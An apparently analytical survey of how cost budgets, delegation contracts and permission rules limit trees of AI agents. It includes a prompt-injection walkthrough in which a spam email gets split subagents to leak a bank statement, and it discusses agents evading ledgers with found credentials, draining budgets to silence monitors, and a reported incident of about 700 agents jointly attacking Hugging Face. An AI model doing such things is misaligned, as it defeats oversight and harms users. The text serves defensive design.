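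Someone could deliberately waste a shared budget with a web page that traps a subagent in a loop, which would stop the whole tree of agents. An agent could also use up the budget to stop a sibling from checking its work. Monitors should therefore not depend on the budget of the agents they watch. Inspect pauses its limits on tokens, turns and money while a monitor or a model that approves actions is running. The reported cost of a test can then exceed its cap, but this seems a minor drawback if it prevents the agent from stopping the monitor by using up the budget.

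#### Reserved shares

One remedy is to guarantee some of the money to each agent. A ceiling for each subagent does this only if the ceilings fit into the pot together. With a total budget $B$, at most $n$ subagents, a ceiling $c$ for each and a reserve $r$ for the lead, the condition is

$$n c + r \le B.$$

In the example, $c$ = $2 and $r$ = $1 leave room for four subagents, and a fifth would break the guarantee. Claude Code doesn't limit the total number of subagents, so a fixed ceiling for each can't guarantee anything to those that start late. Reserving money also splits the budget, so one agent can run out while another's share goes unused. A compromise is to reserve only the lead's $1. The lead could then still produce an answer in the slow version of the example, but in the fast version it would have three half-finished reports.

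In Docker Agent, the whole run stops when any budget runs out. If a developer gave the fourth subagent its own $2 budget, in addition to the $10 for the run, that budget would limit spending but wouldn't help the other subagents finish. In the fast version, the run would stop after 24 seconds, when the group had spent $2.60 and the three useful subagents had barely started.

In Inspect, a tester can avoid this by offering a subagent to the main agent as a tool with its own limit. When the subagent reaches that limit, the main agent gets a message saying so and the test continues. The subagent's tokens also count towards the limit for the whole test, so total usage is still capped.

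#### Priorities

Linux can give control groups different weights. If one group has three times the weight of another and both are busy, it gets three times as much processor time. This works well because processor time renews itself, so a low-priority process may slow the others down now but can't use up the next minute's processor time. A fixed budget of money isn't replenished, so a low-priority subagent that keeps spending will still use it all up, though it will take longer.

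Priorities do help if the less important agents have to stop earlier. Stopping the fourth subagent when $5 was left would have saved the job in both versions of the example. But the lead agent would have to identify the least important subagent in advance, and it presumably started all four because they all seemed useful.

TokenOps checks whether an agent keeps repeating the same action with the same result. If so, it first inserts a correction into the agent's conversation. When spending reaches about 80% of the budget, it can switch the agent to a cheaper model and tell it to answer with what it has. It stops the run only as a last resort.

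Microsoft reports that TokenOps reduced the average cost of a run from $0.068 to $0.014 in 27 trials and raised the number of runs that finished within the cap from 18 to 26. These results come from a small test by the developers, who compared TokenOps with no cost control. They don't show how TokenOps compares with a plain shared cap, or how many of the cheaper answers were correct.

#### Partial results

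The easiest remedy is to keep the work that subagents have already done. Claude Code can limit the number of turns for a particular kind of subagent. When such a subagent reaches its limit, Claude Code returns its output marked as partial. Without that mark, the parent might mistake half a security review for a clean result. The parent can also have the subagent continue, so the limit only pauses its work.

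When the budget runs out for Anthropic's hosted agents, the whole session pauses. The conversation and files are kept, and work resumes when someone raises or removes the budget. In Docker Agent, the developer has to edit the configuration to raise a budget. Pausing wastes less and lets a person see why the money ran out. But neither approach makes it safe to stop at an arbitrary point. If an agent shuts down the old version of a website and runs out of money before it starts the new one, the website stays offline even if the agent's notes are saved.

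For most agent trees, the best arrangement is probably a firm limit on the whole tree, a smaller limit for each subagent that stops only that subagent, and a reserve for the lead agent. If a subagent's limit is too low, its partial results reduce the damage. This takes more work to configure than a single limit, and the developer still has to guess how much a subtask should use.

### What cost limits achieve for safety

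Docker and Anthropic designed their budgets to control spending, and OpenClaw limits the number of child agents to prevent "runaway fan-out from a single orchestrator". UK AISI recommends limits mainly so that a test doesn't run forever when a model is stuck. These limits all have some safety value too. An attack that needs millions of tokens of reasoning can't happen within a budget of a few thousand, as long as the count covers every agent involved. A cap on how many agents run at once also slows a group down and gives people fewer transcripts to follow at once.

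But the cost of an action is a poor measure of the harm it can do. UK AISI's documentation includes an example price list, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, it costs about 4 cents for an agent to read 20,000 tokens and write a 100-token command. A $5 budget pays for roughly 120 such commands, and a single one can delete a company's database.

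A spending limit doesn't fix the number of actions either. The same list has a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, at a twentieth of the price. A lead agent that delegated the work to subagents on that model could issue over 2,400 commands for $5. Delegating to cheaper models is ordinary good practice, and Anthropic lists it among the benefits of subagents. But it would allow twenty times as many decisions on the same budget, which matters for a guarantee that weakens with every decision, like a quantilizer's. Such a guarantee would need a separate limit on the number of decisions.

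Even a count of commands can miss most of what happens, since one command can start a script that sends ten thousand emails. The harness records a single tool call, and the script uses no tokens. A control group would include the script, but its limits would hardly restrict the emails because sending them takes so little processor time. Limiting emails requires counting them at the mail server.

Cost limits are also looser than a safety limit should be. Docker checks its budgets between turns, so the turn in progress always finishes. Anthropic's hosted service lets every thread (one agent's line of work) complete its current request, and Anthropic gives the example of a session with a 50-cent budget that stops at 53 cents. Overspending by 3 cents is harmless, but a safety limit with the same delay may let through an irreversible action that does harm. Docker's counters also go back to zero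 when its server restarts, even if the old conversation continues.

The most important gap in all these tools is that a budget covers only one session, query or test, so starting another brings a new budget. Anthropic lets a company set a budget for a deployment, which starts sessions automatically, but the service copies that budget to each session, so a hundred sessions with a budget of $20 each can spend $2,000. An agent with a command line might also start a second session itself, and the harness would treat it as unrelated.

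If the second session runs on the same machine, a control group still includes it, because the kernel places child processes in their parent's group by default, even if the harness doesn't track them. But the kernel's limits cover processor time and memory, and an agent uses little of either while its model runs on a remote server. The model's provider can add up the usage of both sessions if they share an account. A cap on that total groups agents by common ownership, so it works even for agents that share no parent process. The cap also covers the account's ordinary work, so it has to be high, and one runaway session can use up the allowance of everyone else in the company.

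## Agent Contracts and later protocols: keeping delegated budgets within the original sum

In most of the tools above, a developer sets one counter that caps a whole tree of agents. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) lets the agents hand out budgets themselves. Each agent works under a contract that fixes its task, tools, deadline and budget for each resource. If it delegates, it writes a contract for each subagent, and the budgets in those contracts may not add up to more than its own.

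Ye and Tan begin with a research system in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days, and nobody noticed until a $47,000 bill arrived. The system had no budget, so almost any cap would have stopped it. The rule for delegated budgets guards against a less obvious failure, in which every agent has a cap but the caps add up to more than anyone meant to spend.

### Why the total stays within the first budget

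Suppose a lead agent has 100 tokens and gives 50 to each of two subagents. The subagents' budgets add up to 100, as the rule requires. But if the lead agent also uses 100 tokens itself, the group uses 200. If the subagents delegate in the same way, each further level can use another 100. The rule therefore has to count the tokens a parent uses as well as those it delegates.

Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, ran into this problem in the middle of their proof. With the weaker rule, they could show only that a parent and its descendants use no more than the parent's budget plus the parent's own use. They then switched to the stronger rule, which is the inequality Wang uses for split budgets. If an agent $A$ has a budget $B_A$, uses $c_A$ itself and gives $B_u$ to each subagent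 $u$, then

$$c_A + \sum_u B_u \le B_A.$$

Let $T_A$ be the total used by $A$ and all the agents below it. The claim is that $T_A \le B_A$ for every agent in the tree.

The proof starts with the agents that have no subagents. For them $T_A$ is just $c_A$, which the rule keeps within $B_A$. Now take an agent whose subagents all satisfy the claim, so that $T_u \le B_u$ for each of them. Then

$$T_A = c_A + \sum_u T_u \;\le\; c_A + \sum_u B_u \;\le\; B_A,$$

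and the agent satisfies the claim too. Repeating this step, level by level, eventually reaches the first agent. The whole tree therefore uses no more than the first agent's budget, however many agents it contains.

The same argument works for anything that adds up across agents, including the decision counts and bits of selection that matter for quantilizers. It is short because the assumptions do most of the work:

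| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every amount is zero or more | a parent gives away a negative amount and gains from it |
| Nobody can spend or give away the same allowance twice | two subagents each receive the last 10 tokens |
| Budgets come only from the parent, and the first agent gets its own only once | a restarted session brings a fresh budget |
| A subagent returns only what it has not used | a parent lends out tokens that a subagent already spent, the gap in L3M's proof |
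| The software blocks any step that could cost more than the agent has left | the last step goes over the limit |
| The ledger records all use at its full cost | an agent works through an account that nobody is counting |
| The tree has a finite number of agents | the proof has no lowest level to start from |

Talluri and colleagues state three assumptions: every tool call has a fixed cost, searches have a limited depth, so every run ends, and an agent has finitely many options at each step. They leave most of the items in the table to the software. The induction doesn't use the third assumption.

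Even the most obvious line in the table can fail in practice. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) reports such a fault in an early version (0.0.3) of the Python library of the same name. When one agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the child's allowance from the parent's. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 100 tokens that gave a child −50 ended up with 150.

The two balances still added up to 100, so a check on the sum would not have caught the error. But the parent could now spend 150 tokens, and it could repeat this to get more. Version 0.0.4 requires every amount to be finite and non-negative. It also fixes another fault, which let a run continue after it had used up its dollar budget. Sikaroudi's published experiments provide no evidence about the budgets because they concern a different feature, which makes customer-service agents wait for a clear "yes"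 before they change a booking.

### No violations, but 16,000 tokens over budget

Ye and Tan tested their rule on a pipeline of three agents: one searches the web, one analyses the findings and one writes the report. They ran the pipeline with and without budgets on 50 topics from technology, science, business, health and society. With budgets, the three agents had at most 100,000 tokens between them, and the researcher could make at most six web searches. The agents could also see their budgets in their prompts.

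None of the 50 runs with budgets broke the allocation rule, but in one of them, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it.

Both results can be true because the allocation rule applies only to the budgets the lead agent hands out. The software compares these with the lead agent's own budget before the work starts and refuses any that don't fit. Zero violations in 50 runs is therefore evidence that this check works, but very little evidence of how the agents behave. The software receives a call's token count only when the call returns, so it can refuse the next call but can't shorten the one in progress.

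If the monitor checked after every step, as Ye and Tan describe, the agent was under 40,000 tokens before its final step, so that step must have used more than 16,000. The other two agents could still have used their own shares. If those came to 60,000 tokens, the group could have used 116,000 without breaking the allocation rule. Ye and Tan recommend holding back 10 to 15% of the total for unexpected usage, but even 15% of 100,000 tokens would not quite have covered this overshoot.

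The comparison with unlimited agents only weakly supports the idea that budgets make results more reliable. Language models graded the reports, and the variance of the grades was about 27 times lower with budgets. Most of that difference came from one unlimited run that failed badly. Without that run, the variance was only 1.4 times lower.

In another experiment, with 70 programming problems, agents with budgets used 90% fewer tokens than agents without them, but solved 53% of the problems rather than 60%. The difference in success was not statistically significant, but a test of this size can't rule out a real loss of several percentage points. The agents with budgets also had three rounds to revise their code while the others had six, so the savings may have come from the cap on rounds rather than the token budget. Ye and Tan, who are independent researchers, tested their own system using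 Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, which are small models by 2026 standards.

### Overshoot with several agents

Let $L$ be the budget limit and $m$ the most that one call can use. A single agent that may start a call whenever it has any budget left can use almost $L + m$ in total.

If $n$ subagents share the budget and each makes one call at a time, all $n$ can have a call in progress when the budget runs out. The total can then approach

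$$L + n \cdot m.$$

Under a split budget, each subagent can overshoot its own share once. What matters then is the number of subagents over the whole run, $N$, which may be much larger than the number running at once. The total can approach $L + N \cdot m$, unless the software deducts each overshoot from what the parent has left. With a limit of 100,000 tokens and up to 16,000 per call, this gives:

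| Subagents at once | Subagents over the run | Shared budget, checked between calls | Split budget, checked between calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 260,000 | 260,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 260,000 | 1,700,000 |

In the last row, each subagent's share is 1,000 tokens, so a single long call can use sixteen times that amount. Dividing a budget into very small shares makes this kind of overrun worse.

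The remedy is to reserve the largest possible cost before each call, much as a hotel blocks a deposit on a guest's card. Let $U$ be the tokens already used and $H$ the tokens on hold for calls in progress. The software allows another call only if

$$U + H + m \le L.$$

The software then adds $m$ to $H$. When the call returns, it adds the actual cost to $U$ and subtracts $m$ from $H$. Since the actual cost is never more than $m$, the sum $U + H$ never exceeds $L$, even with many calls in progress. Because the counters are shared, the software has to handle requests one at a time.

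*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, from 21 agent frameworks. Its wider catalogue includes 11 cases where a program delegated to several agents at once and lost track of their shared budget. Khan reproduced this mistake in a test program, which overspent in all 30 runs. Three versions that handled the budget properly, including a Python counter with a lock, never overspent in 30 runs each.

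Khan's solution is a library in Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns a value. The compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or uses it after giving it away. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter kept to the limit just as well, so the library's advantage is that it prevents careless programmers from getting delegation wrong. Khan also tested Ye and Tan's Agent Contracts under a tight limit, and it performed about as well as the library and the counter. The test was small and Khan designed one of the systems compared, but it is at least an outside check on Agent Contracts.

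Khan's default method ties up money by reserving four to six times what the calls end up costing. A service that runs 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each would put about $3,000 on hold to spend $500. In the example above, only six calls can be in progress at once, even if a typical call uses 3,000 tokens, because a seventh would raise the holds to 112,000. Counting the tokens exactly before each call brings the reservation close to the real cost, but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

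A more serious difficulty is that $m$ may be unknown. Some models reason at length before they answer, and providers charge for this hidden text too. According to Khan, the usual cap on output length does not bound these charges, so the guarantee excludes reasoning models and users have to rely on the provider's own settings. This is a large exception, because many of the strongest current models reason this way. Concordat has a related weakness. It caps each response at the number of tokens remaining, but the call also uses tokens to read its input, which may be long.

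### Checking the plan before any model runs

Talluri and colleagues built a coding system that checks budgets before it calls any model. The system first examines the code and selects the agents needed for the job. It gives each agent limits on steps, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs. It then adds up the planned budgets for every parent and rejects the plan if any sum is too high. This check takes time proportional to the size of the plan.

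Such a check can reject an overcommitted plan before any of the budget is used. A check during the run may find the same problem only after the lead agent has used most of its budget, leaving too little for the subagents. However, an early check covers only the agents in the plan. If an agent needs another helper partway through, the software has to check the budgets again.

The paper's example of the check uses a weaker rule than the proof requires, because it ignores the parent's own use. A lead agent has 30 steps and 100 tool calls. Its three subagents have 15, 10 and 5 steps, and 50, 35 and 15 tool calls. The plan passes because the subagents' limits add up to exactly 30 and 100. Under the rule that the proof requires, the lead agent could not take any steps or call any tools itself. Designers can fix this by including an allocation for the lead agent in the sum.

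A valid plan doesn't guarantee that the agents will follow it, so the system also counts what they use during the run. Before each step, the software checks whether the agent has reached any of its limits. It then calls the model, runs every tool call the model requests, and only afterwards adds them to the count. An agent that has made 49 of its 50 tool calls passes the check. If the model then requests ten more, the agent ends with 59. Even if every tool call uses a fixed amount of the budget, as the proof assumes, this loop never checks whether the next step fits within what is left.

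Token costs vary, so the proof limits only average use. Talluri and colleagues add a formula for the chance of a large overrun, taking 6,000 tokens as the most that one step uses. For an agent with their smallest standard budget, 10,000 tokens over five steps, the formula shows only that the chance of using twice that much is below about 33%, which is a weak safety guarantee.

The four independent researchers tested the budgets on five short pipelines in a simplified stand-in for a real coding environment. The system completed all five and recovered from the two faults the researchers introduced. Their other main result was that the system chooses the right team of agents more often than a simple keyword method, which is irrelevant to whether the limits hold.

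### How a lost message can spend the same allowance twice

So far, the ledger has always recorded whether a step happened, but when agents run on several machines, a message can be lost. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how a lost message defeats the allocation rule. Suppose a company allows a lead agent to make two payments, and the lead agent lets workers A and B make one each.

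1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request to the bank, but the reply gets lost.
3. The software that manages the workers waits for a while, decides that A has failed, and returns A's payment to the lead agent.
4. The lead agent gives this payment to B, which makes it.
5. The bank, which was only slow, completes A's original request.

The group has made three payments but had permission for only two. Nobody broke the allocation rule, because the lead agent never handed out more than its ledger showed. A longer wait does not solve the problem, because the bank might still take longer.

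Zhu and Wang's protocol treats A's payment as possibly spent until someone knows what happened. After the reply is lost, the ledger shows one payment made and one on hold. Nothing is left to return to the lead agent, so B can't pay again.

The hold can end in three ways. Every payment has to pass through a gateway, which records each request it accepts. If the gateway confirms the payment, the ledger moves it from "on hold" to "used". If the gateway certifies that it never accepted the request and will refuse it from now on, the payment becomes available again. If neither answer ever comes, an administrator can write the payment off for good. At every moment, then,

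$$\text{available} + \text{in transit} + \text{reserved} + \text{on hold} + \text{used} + \text{written off} = \text{issued},$$

where "in transit" means on the way from one agent to another, and "reserved" means set aside for a request that can't have gone out yet.

The software saves the hold to disk before it sends the request, so the record that a payment may be under way survives a crash. If the software retries the request, it uses the same identification number, and the gateway returns the earlier result instead of paying twice. The drawback of this caution is that part of the budget may stay on hold for a long time or be lost for good.

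Suppose a shared budget has one payment left when two groups of agents lose contact with each other. If each group may spend without asking the other, both can make the payment, because neither can see whether the other already has. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can let both groups go ahead and also guarantee that only one payment happens, so at least one group has to wait. Under a split budget, each group can continue with its own share, which is a good reason to split budgets when agents work on machines that may lose contact.

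Agents can also create budget by accident when they combine their work. If two branches report the same 10 unspent tokens to a reviewer, the reviewer must not count them as 20. The protocol tracks where each unit came from and prevents overlapping balances from being merged.

Zhu and Wang, of the company Accentrust, used software to search many possible sequences of events for violations. They also tested a small version with two processes and a database, crashing it at awkward moments. The limit held in every case they tried. Their tests also caught versions with deliberate faults, including one that returned the budget after a timeout. These are reasonable tests for a protocol, but nobody outside the team ran them, and they involved no language models or real payment system. The proofs rest on nine assumptions, including that saved records survive a crash, that the gateway can enforce a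 maximum for every charge, and that no agent can bypass the gateway.

### Use that never reaches the ledger

An agent that wants more than its budget has the most to gain from bypassing the gateway. For example, it could find an access key that a programmer left in some code and use it to run ten more agents on another company's account. The inequality would still hold for everything in the ledger, but the ledger would show none of the ten agents' work because they would be outside the tree it covers.

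Zhu and Wang explicitly exclude agents with direct credentials and hidden channels from their guarantee. Khan's bound likewise covers only the spending that a provider reports. Free online services, a model on a local machine and people who agree to help can all add to what the group does without appearing in the ledger. The safety value of these proofs therefore depends on the controls on keys and network access. The proofs are useful for limiting the whole group if agents can reach a model only through a gateway that records their usage, but if agents can find other computing power, the proofs limit only the part that the group's owner pays for.

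An agent can still do harm within its budget. Talluri and colleagues argue that limiting an agent's resources also limits the damage, because the agent "cannot run away". This is true of damage that takes many steps, but a single message can leak a customer list. Zhu and Wang's budgets come closer to a safety limit because they can cover payments, messages or changes to a live system. In one of their examples, an agent that handles emergencies may make at most 20 such changes. The protocol can ensure that the agent and its helpers make no more than 20 between them, even if some crash, but all 20 could be harmful. Preventing that requires limits on what the agents may change and on which permissions they may combine.

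## The Rule of Two and Bounded Agents: permissions that are safe apart and unsafe together

Payments and tool calls add up, so one counter can limit them for a whole agent tree. Permissions need a different kind of limit, because two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) restricts such combinations to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and a model follows them as if they came from its user.

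Meta considers prompt injection an unsolved weakness of all language models. Until developers can reliably detect it, an agent without supervision should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to collect the private contents of the inbox and send them to the attacker. The theft works only if the assistant can read the spam (A), see the inbox (B) and send email (C), so removing any one of these abilities prevents it. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A, or run in a test environment without real data, which removes B. To remove C, it could send email only to trusted recipients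 or after a person has checked the draft. An agent that needs all three abilities needs approval from a person or "another reliable means of validation".

### Two subagents that each follow the rule

Suppose a developer splits the email assistant into two subagents, a reader and a sender. The reader opens incoming mail and can search the inbox but can't send anything, so it has A and B. The sender can look up private contacts and send email but never opens incoming mail, so it has B and C. The two exchange messages because the sender needs to be told what to write.

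1. A spam message tells the reader to find the user's latest bank statement and have it sent to "the accountant", at an address the attacker owns.
2. The reader searches the inbox, as its permissions allow, and passes the statement and the address to the sender.
3. The sender emails the statement, as its permissions allow. The request looks like any other request from the reader.

The attacker gets the same document as before the split. If $P_i$ is the set of properties that agent $i$ has, each agent satisfies $|P_i| \le 2$, but the pair has all three. The rule has to apply to the union:

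$$\left| \bigcup_i P_i \right| \le 2.$$

Meta's Rule of Two applies to an agent within a session, and Meta describes a new session as one with a fresh context window. Subagents normally start with a fresh window, so a developer could easily mistake each one for a new session. But a fresh window removes an injected instruction only if no message carries the instruction over.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves the general point with three capabilities. One agent has $u_1$, another has $u_2$, and anyone with both can obtain a forbidden capability $f$, which neither agent can reach alone. Spera grants that the example is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Still, it leads to a useful test. A group is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include one of the minimal unsafe sets. Under the Rule of Two, A, B and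 C form such a set.

Approving agents one at a time can't replace this test. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no list of approved agents can allow exactly the safe pairs. Suppose some agents hold locked files and others hold keys. File 1 with key 2 is harmless, and so is file 2 with key 1, so all four agents belong on the list. But the list then also allows file 1 with key 1, which opens it. A monitor that reads every agent's context could detect the match, but the agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety checks.

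### What the group rule forbids

Under the group rule, the email assistant needs supervision no matter how many subagents share the work. So does a coding team in which one subagent searches the web, another reads private code and a third publishes changes, even though each subagent has only one of the three properties. Much of what people use agent trees for would need supervision under this rule. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit within the Rule of Two, such as background processes where waiting for a person is disruptive.

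Grouping agents by common ownership would forbid even more. A company may have a chatbot that talks to strangers and a payroll agent that makes payments, and together they have all three properties even if they never communicate. A better test for grouping agents is whether information can pass from one to another, and in which direction. Anything that receives messages from the reader receives untrusted text and perhaps private data. If messages go only from the sender to the reader, the attack fails, because the reader can't ask the sender to send an email. A folder that both can write to would make the attack possible again.

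Meta also lets an agent change its properties during a session. For example, it can browse the web with A and C, then lose the ability to communicate externally and get access to internal systems. In a group, every member has to lose that ability, because any member that kept it could send out what the others find.

Another option is to keep the channel but make it very narrow. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into an Explore Agent, which reads untrusted text, and a Safe Agent, which acts. The Explore Agent can send only short hints about the next step. Software cuts off or blocks longer hints, and a detector checks every hint for injected instructions. Hu and colleagues report that this prevented prompt injection attacks in their tests while the agents remained useful.

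Their defence relies on the observation that successful attacks on the strongest models tend to need long texts. That may change, and "email the statement to this address" is already a short hint. The pair still has all three properties, so a strict group rule would forbid it.

### Six ceilings that combine differently

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) limits combinations of actions with a gateway between the agents and their tools. The gateway records the types of action agents take during a session and has a list of forbidden pairs, such as reading confidential files and sending messages outside the company. If one subagent has read a confidential file, the gateway refuses another's request to send an external email. A subagent gets only the permissions that both its parent and its own role allow, and it inherits every forbidden pair.

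Each session has a delegation budget with six ceilings, which the gateway checks before every action. Each delegation can only keep or lower these ceilings. Muruaga works out the arithmetic only for blast radius, the cumulative reach of damage. The table shows how each quantity would naturally combine across a group.

| Ceiling | Total for a group | What the gateway has to track |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation depth | maximum | each agent's distance from the user |
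| Blast radius | sum of scores, as an approximation | the score of everything the agents have used |
| Irreversible effects | sum | one count of such actions for all agents |
| Sensitivity of data | maximum, unless the data reveals more in combination | the class of each item, and which items the group has together |
| Combination across domains | depends on the combination | the history of all agents' actions |
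| Computing cost | sum | one running total |

Two datasets together can be more sensitive than the maximum of their separate sensitivity levels. For example, an anonymous list of medical appointments and a record of who parked at the clinic may each have a low classification, but an agent that has both may be able to work out who is ill.

Each resource has a blast-radius score between 0 and 1. By default, the number of people or systems affected counts for 40% of the score, the difficulty of undoing the effect for 40%, and the sensitivity of the data for 20%. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14 and an external email 0.78. The gateway deducts the score before the action. By default, each subagent's ceiling is 70% of its parent's.

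Muruaga proves that no agent in a chain can reach more than the agent above it. The proof requires each agent to inherit the amount already used by those above it, but it doesn't account for siblings. Suppose a lead agent has an unused ceiling of 2, so it could send two external emails, for a total of 1.56. Each of its subagents has a ceiling of 1.4 and could send one. If the gateway counts each subagent separately, four of them can together reach 3.12. The theorem still holds for each chain, although the tree has exceeded the original ceiling. To prevent this, all four would have to draw on one shared allowance, as with a conserved token budget.

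Even a single total measures damage only roughly. Three agents that read the same customer record add three times one reader's score to the total, but may expose nothing more. If one agent reads a password and another opens the matching account, they can do far more harm than their combined score reflects.

The list of forbidden combinations covers only those that someone has thought of. For example, an agent can copy a confidential file into an ordinary document and then send that document to an internal contact without completing any forbidden pair. Muruaga's gateway catches this with a forbidden sequence of three actions. Like a shared budget, the list also works only if the gateway checks requests one at a time. Otherwise, two subagents could each get approval for half of a forbidden pair at the same moment.

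### How well the gateway worked

Muruaga first tested the rules without a live model, on 1,054 attacks from a public collection. The gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, which was almost guaranteed because the thefts combined reading with sending and the gateway's list forbade that combination. Removing a single pair from the list let 39.9% of these attempts through. Of the other 510 attacks, which aimed at direct harm, 60.4% succeeded because they needed only one permitted action.

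In another test, software inserted the attacker's tool call after the first legitimate call by Claude Haiku 4.5, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would resist. The test covered 609 combinations of a task and an attack. Data theft succeeded in 75 to 100% of cases without the gateway, depending on the setting, and in none with it. The success rate of attacks that manipulated records, for instance by adding a calendar event, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%, mostly because of a separate check of whether an action fits the user's declared task.

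The gateway also blocked legitimate work. Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points under the strict rules, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some actions. Some tasks need a forbidden pair of actions, such as reading a report and emailing it to a client. The user can declare the pair in advance, but the gateway then allows it for the whole session, so an attacker can use it too.

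These tests mostly cover single agents. For delegation, Muruaga ran 99 scripted scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and all had the expected outcome. These scenarios provide little evidence about many subagents working side by side. An attack that read data in one session and sent it in another succeeded, because the gateway's history covers only one session.

### Who can approve an exception?

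If a group needs all three of Meta's properties, it needs supervision. Meta prefers human approval for now but is researching whether oversight agents could supervise instead. A subagent in the same tree is a poor choice of reviewer, because if the group counts as one agent, it would be approving its own request. The parent may also write the reviewer's instructions, and an injected instruction may reach the reviewer along with the action under review.

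*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a payment protocol that doesn't let agents approve each other's requests. Software outside the agent checks each payment against eight conditions, including the amount, the recipient, the time of day and the remaining budget. If the payment meets them all, it goes through automatically. Otherwise the request goes to the owner's device, with a list of every agent above the one that made it, and expires after 30 minutes by default. Raising a spending limit requires biometric confirmation, such as a fingerprint.

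The owner also has to sign for each new subagent. AESP takes a subagent's limits out of its parent's remaining budget and counts everything the subagent spends against the parent as well.

This works only within one asset, which AESP defines as a particular token on a particular blockchain. The same dollar token on three blockchains counts as three assets, so with a limit of $500 a day for each, an agent could spend $1,500 a day without exceeding any limit. Even amounts of money can't be added across assets until someone converts them to a common unit.

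Sending every exception to one person can also overwhelm them. Wang gives the example of an owner who receives 50 requests in 30 minutes and may start approving them without reading them. A large agent tree makes this more likely, and AESP doesn't yet limit the rate of requests. The protocol has a test plan but no results yet. The protection also fails if an agent can directly reach the software that signs payments.

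### Can a sibling's review still help?

One objection is that a reviewer with its own instructions can catch errors even if it belongs to the same group. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence in *Self-Attribution Bias* that a fresh context helps. They had ten models judge code and actions, either in a new conversation or in the one that contained the work. In one coding test, models judging their own patches in a new conversation ranked a working patch above a broken one about 99% of the time. When they wrote and rated the patch in the same reply, this fell to 89%.

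In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked the document. Merely telling a model that it had produced the work made little difference. A sibling that starts with a fresh context should therefore avoid most of this bias, even on the same model.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, found a smaller benefit. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code and text containing 150 planted errors. A fresh reviewer that saw only the finished work found 27% of the errors, compared with 22% for a subagent that also saw the original prompt. A single review in the original session found 28%, but with more false alarms. On a measure combining errors found and false alarms, the fresh reviewer reliably beat only a second review in the same session. All the reviewers missed more than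 70% of the errors.

Adding reviewers helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of $n$ reviewers have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent reviewers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 in a panel of nine, which made it worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of reviewers would be worth only about 2.6.

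Using different models helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same basic architecture, share more errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. But changing the model family or prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors, and ten judges were equivalent to only 3.51 independent judges.

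This evidence mostly concerns ordinary mistakes. A reviewer that follows the same injected instruction as the agent it reviews, or pursues the same harmful goal, could approve every harmful action, and adding copies of that reviewer wouldn't help.

A sensible arrangement is to let siblings reject a request but not give final approval. A hijacked reviewer could then block useful work, but it couldn't authorise a leak. Siblings could also filter out bad requests so that the owner has fewer to read. The final approval should come from a person, or from a reviewer whose instructions the group can't change.

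## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: separate agents that acted together

Meta's rule and Muruaga's gateway protect against a group of agents only if someone knows which agents are working together. OpenAI did not know this in July 2026, when about 700 of its agents together attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone on a security test.

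OpenAI had started the agents separately and they found each other later, so there was no top-level agent. Some observers at first pictured an agent tree. One question in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) was whether the "top-level agent" had known about the hacking, or whether its subagents' values had drifted away from its own.

Most of the evidence comes from two reports from August 26. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no fee but used OpenAI's models for free, and OpenAI could remove confidential details. They also acknowledge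 that they made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging AI companies from inviting outside investigators in future.

### How the group formed

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to obtain a secret text called a flag. The test's makers estimate that in 30 to 40% of the programs, the flaw doesn't lead to the flag, which makes the task impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

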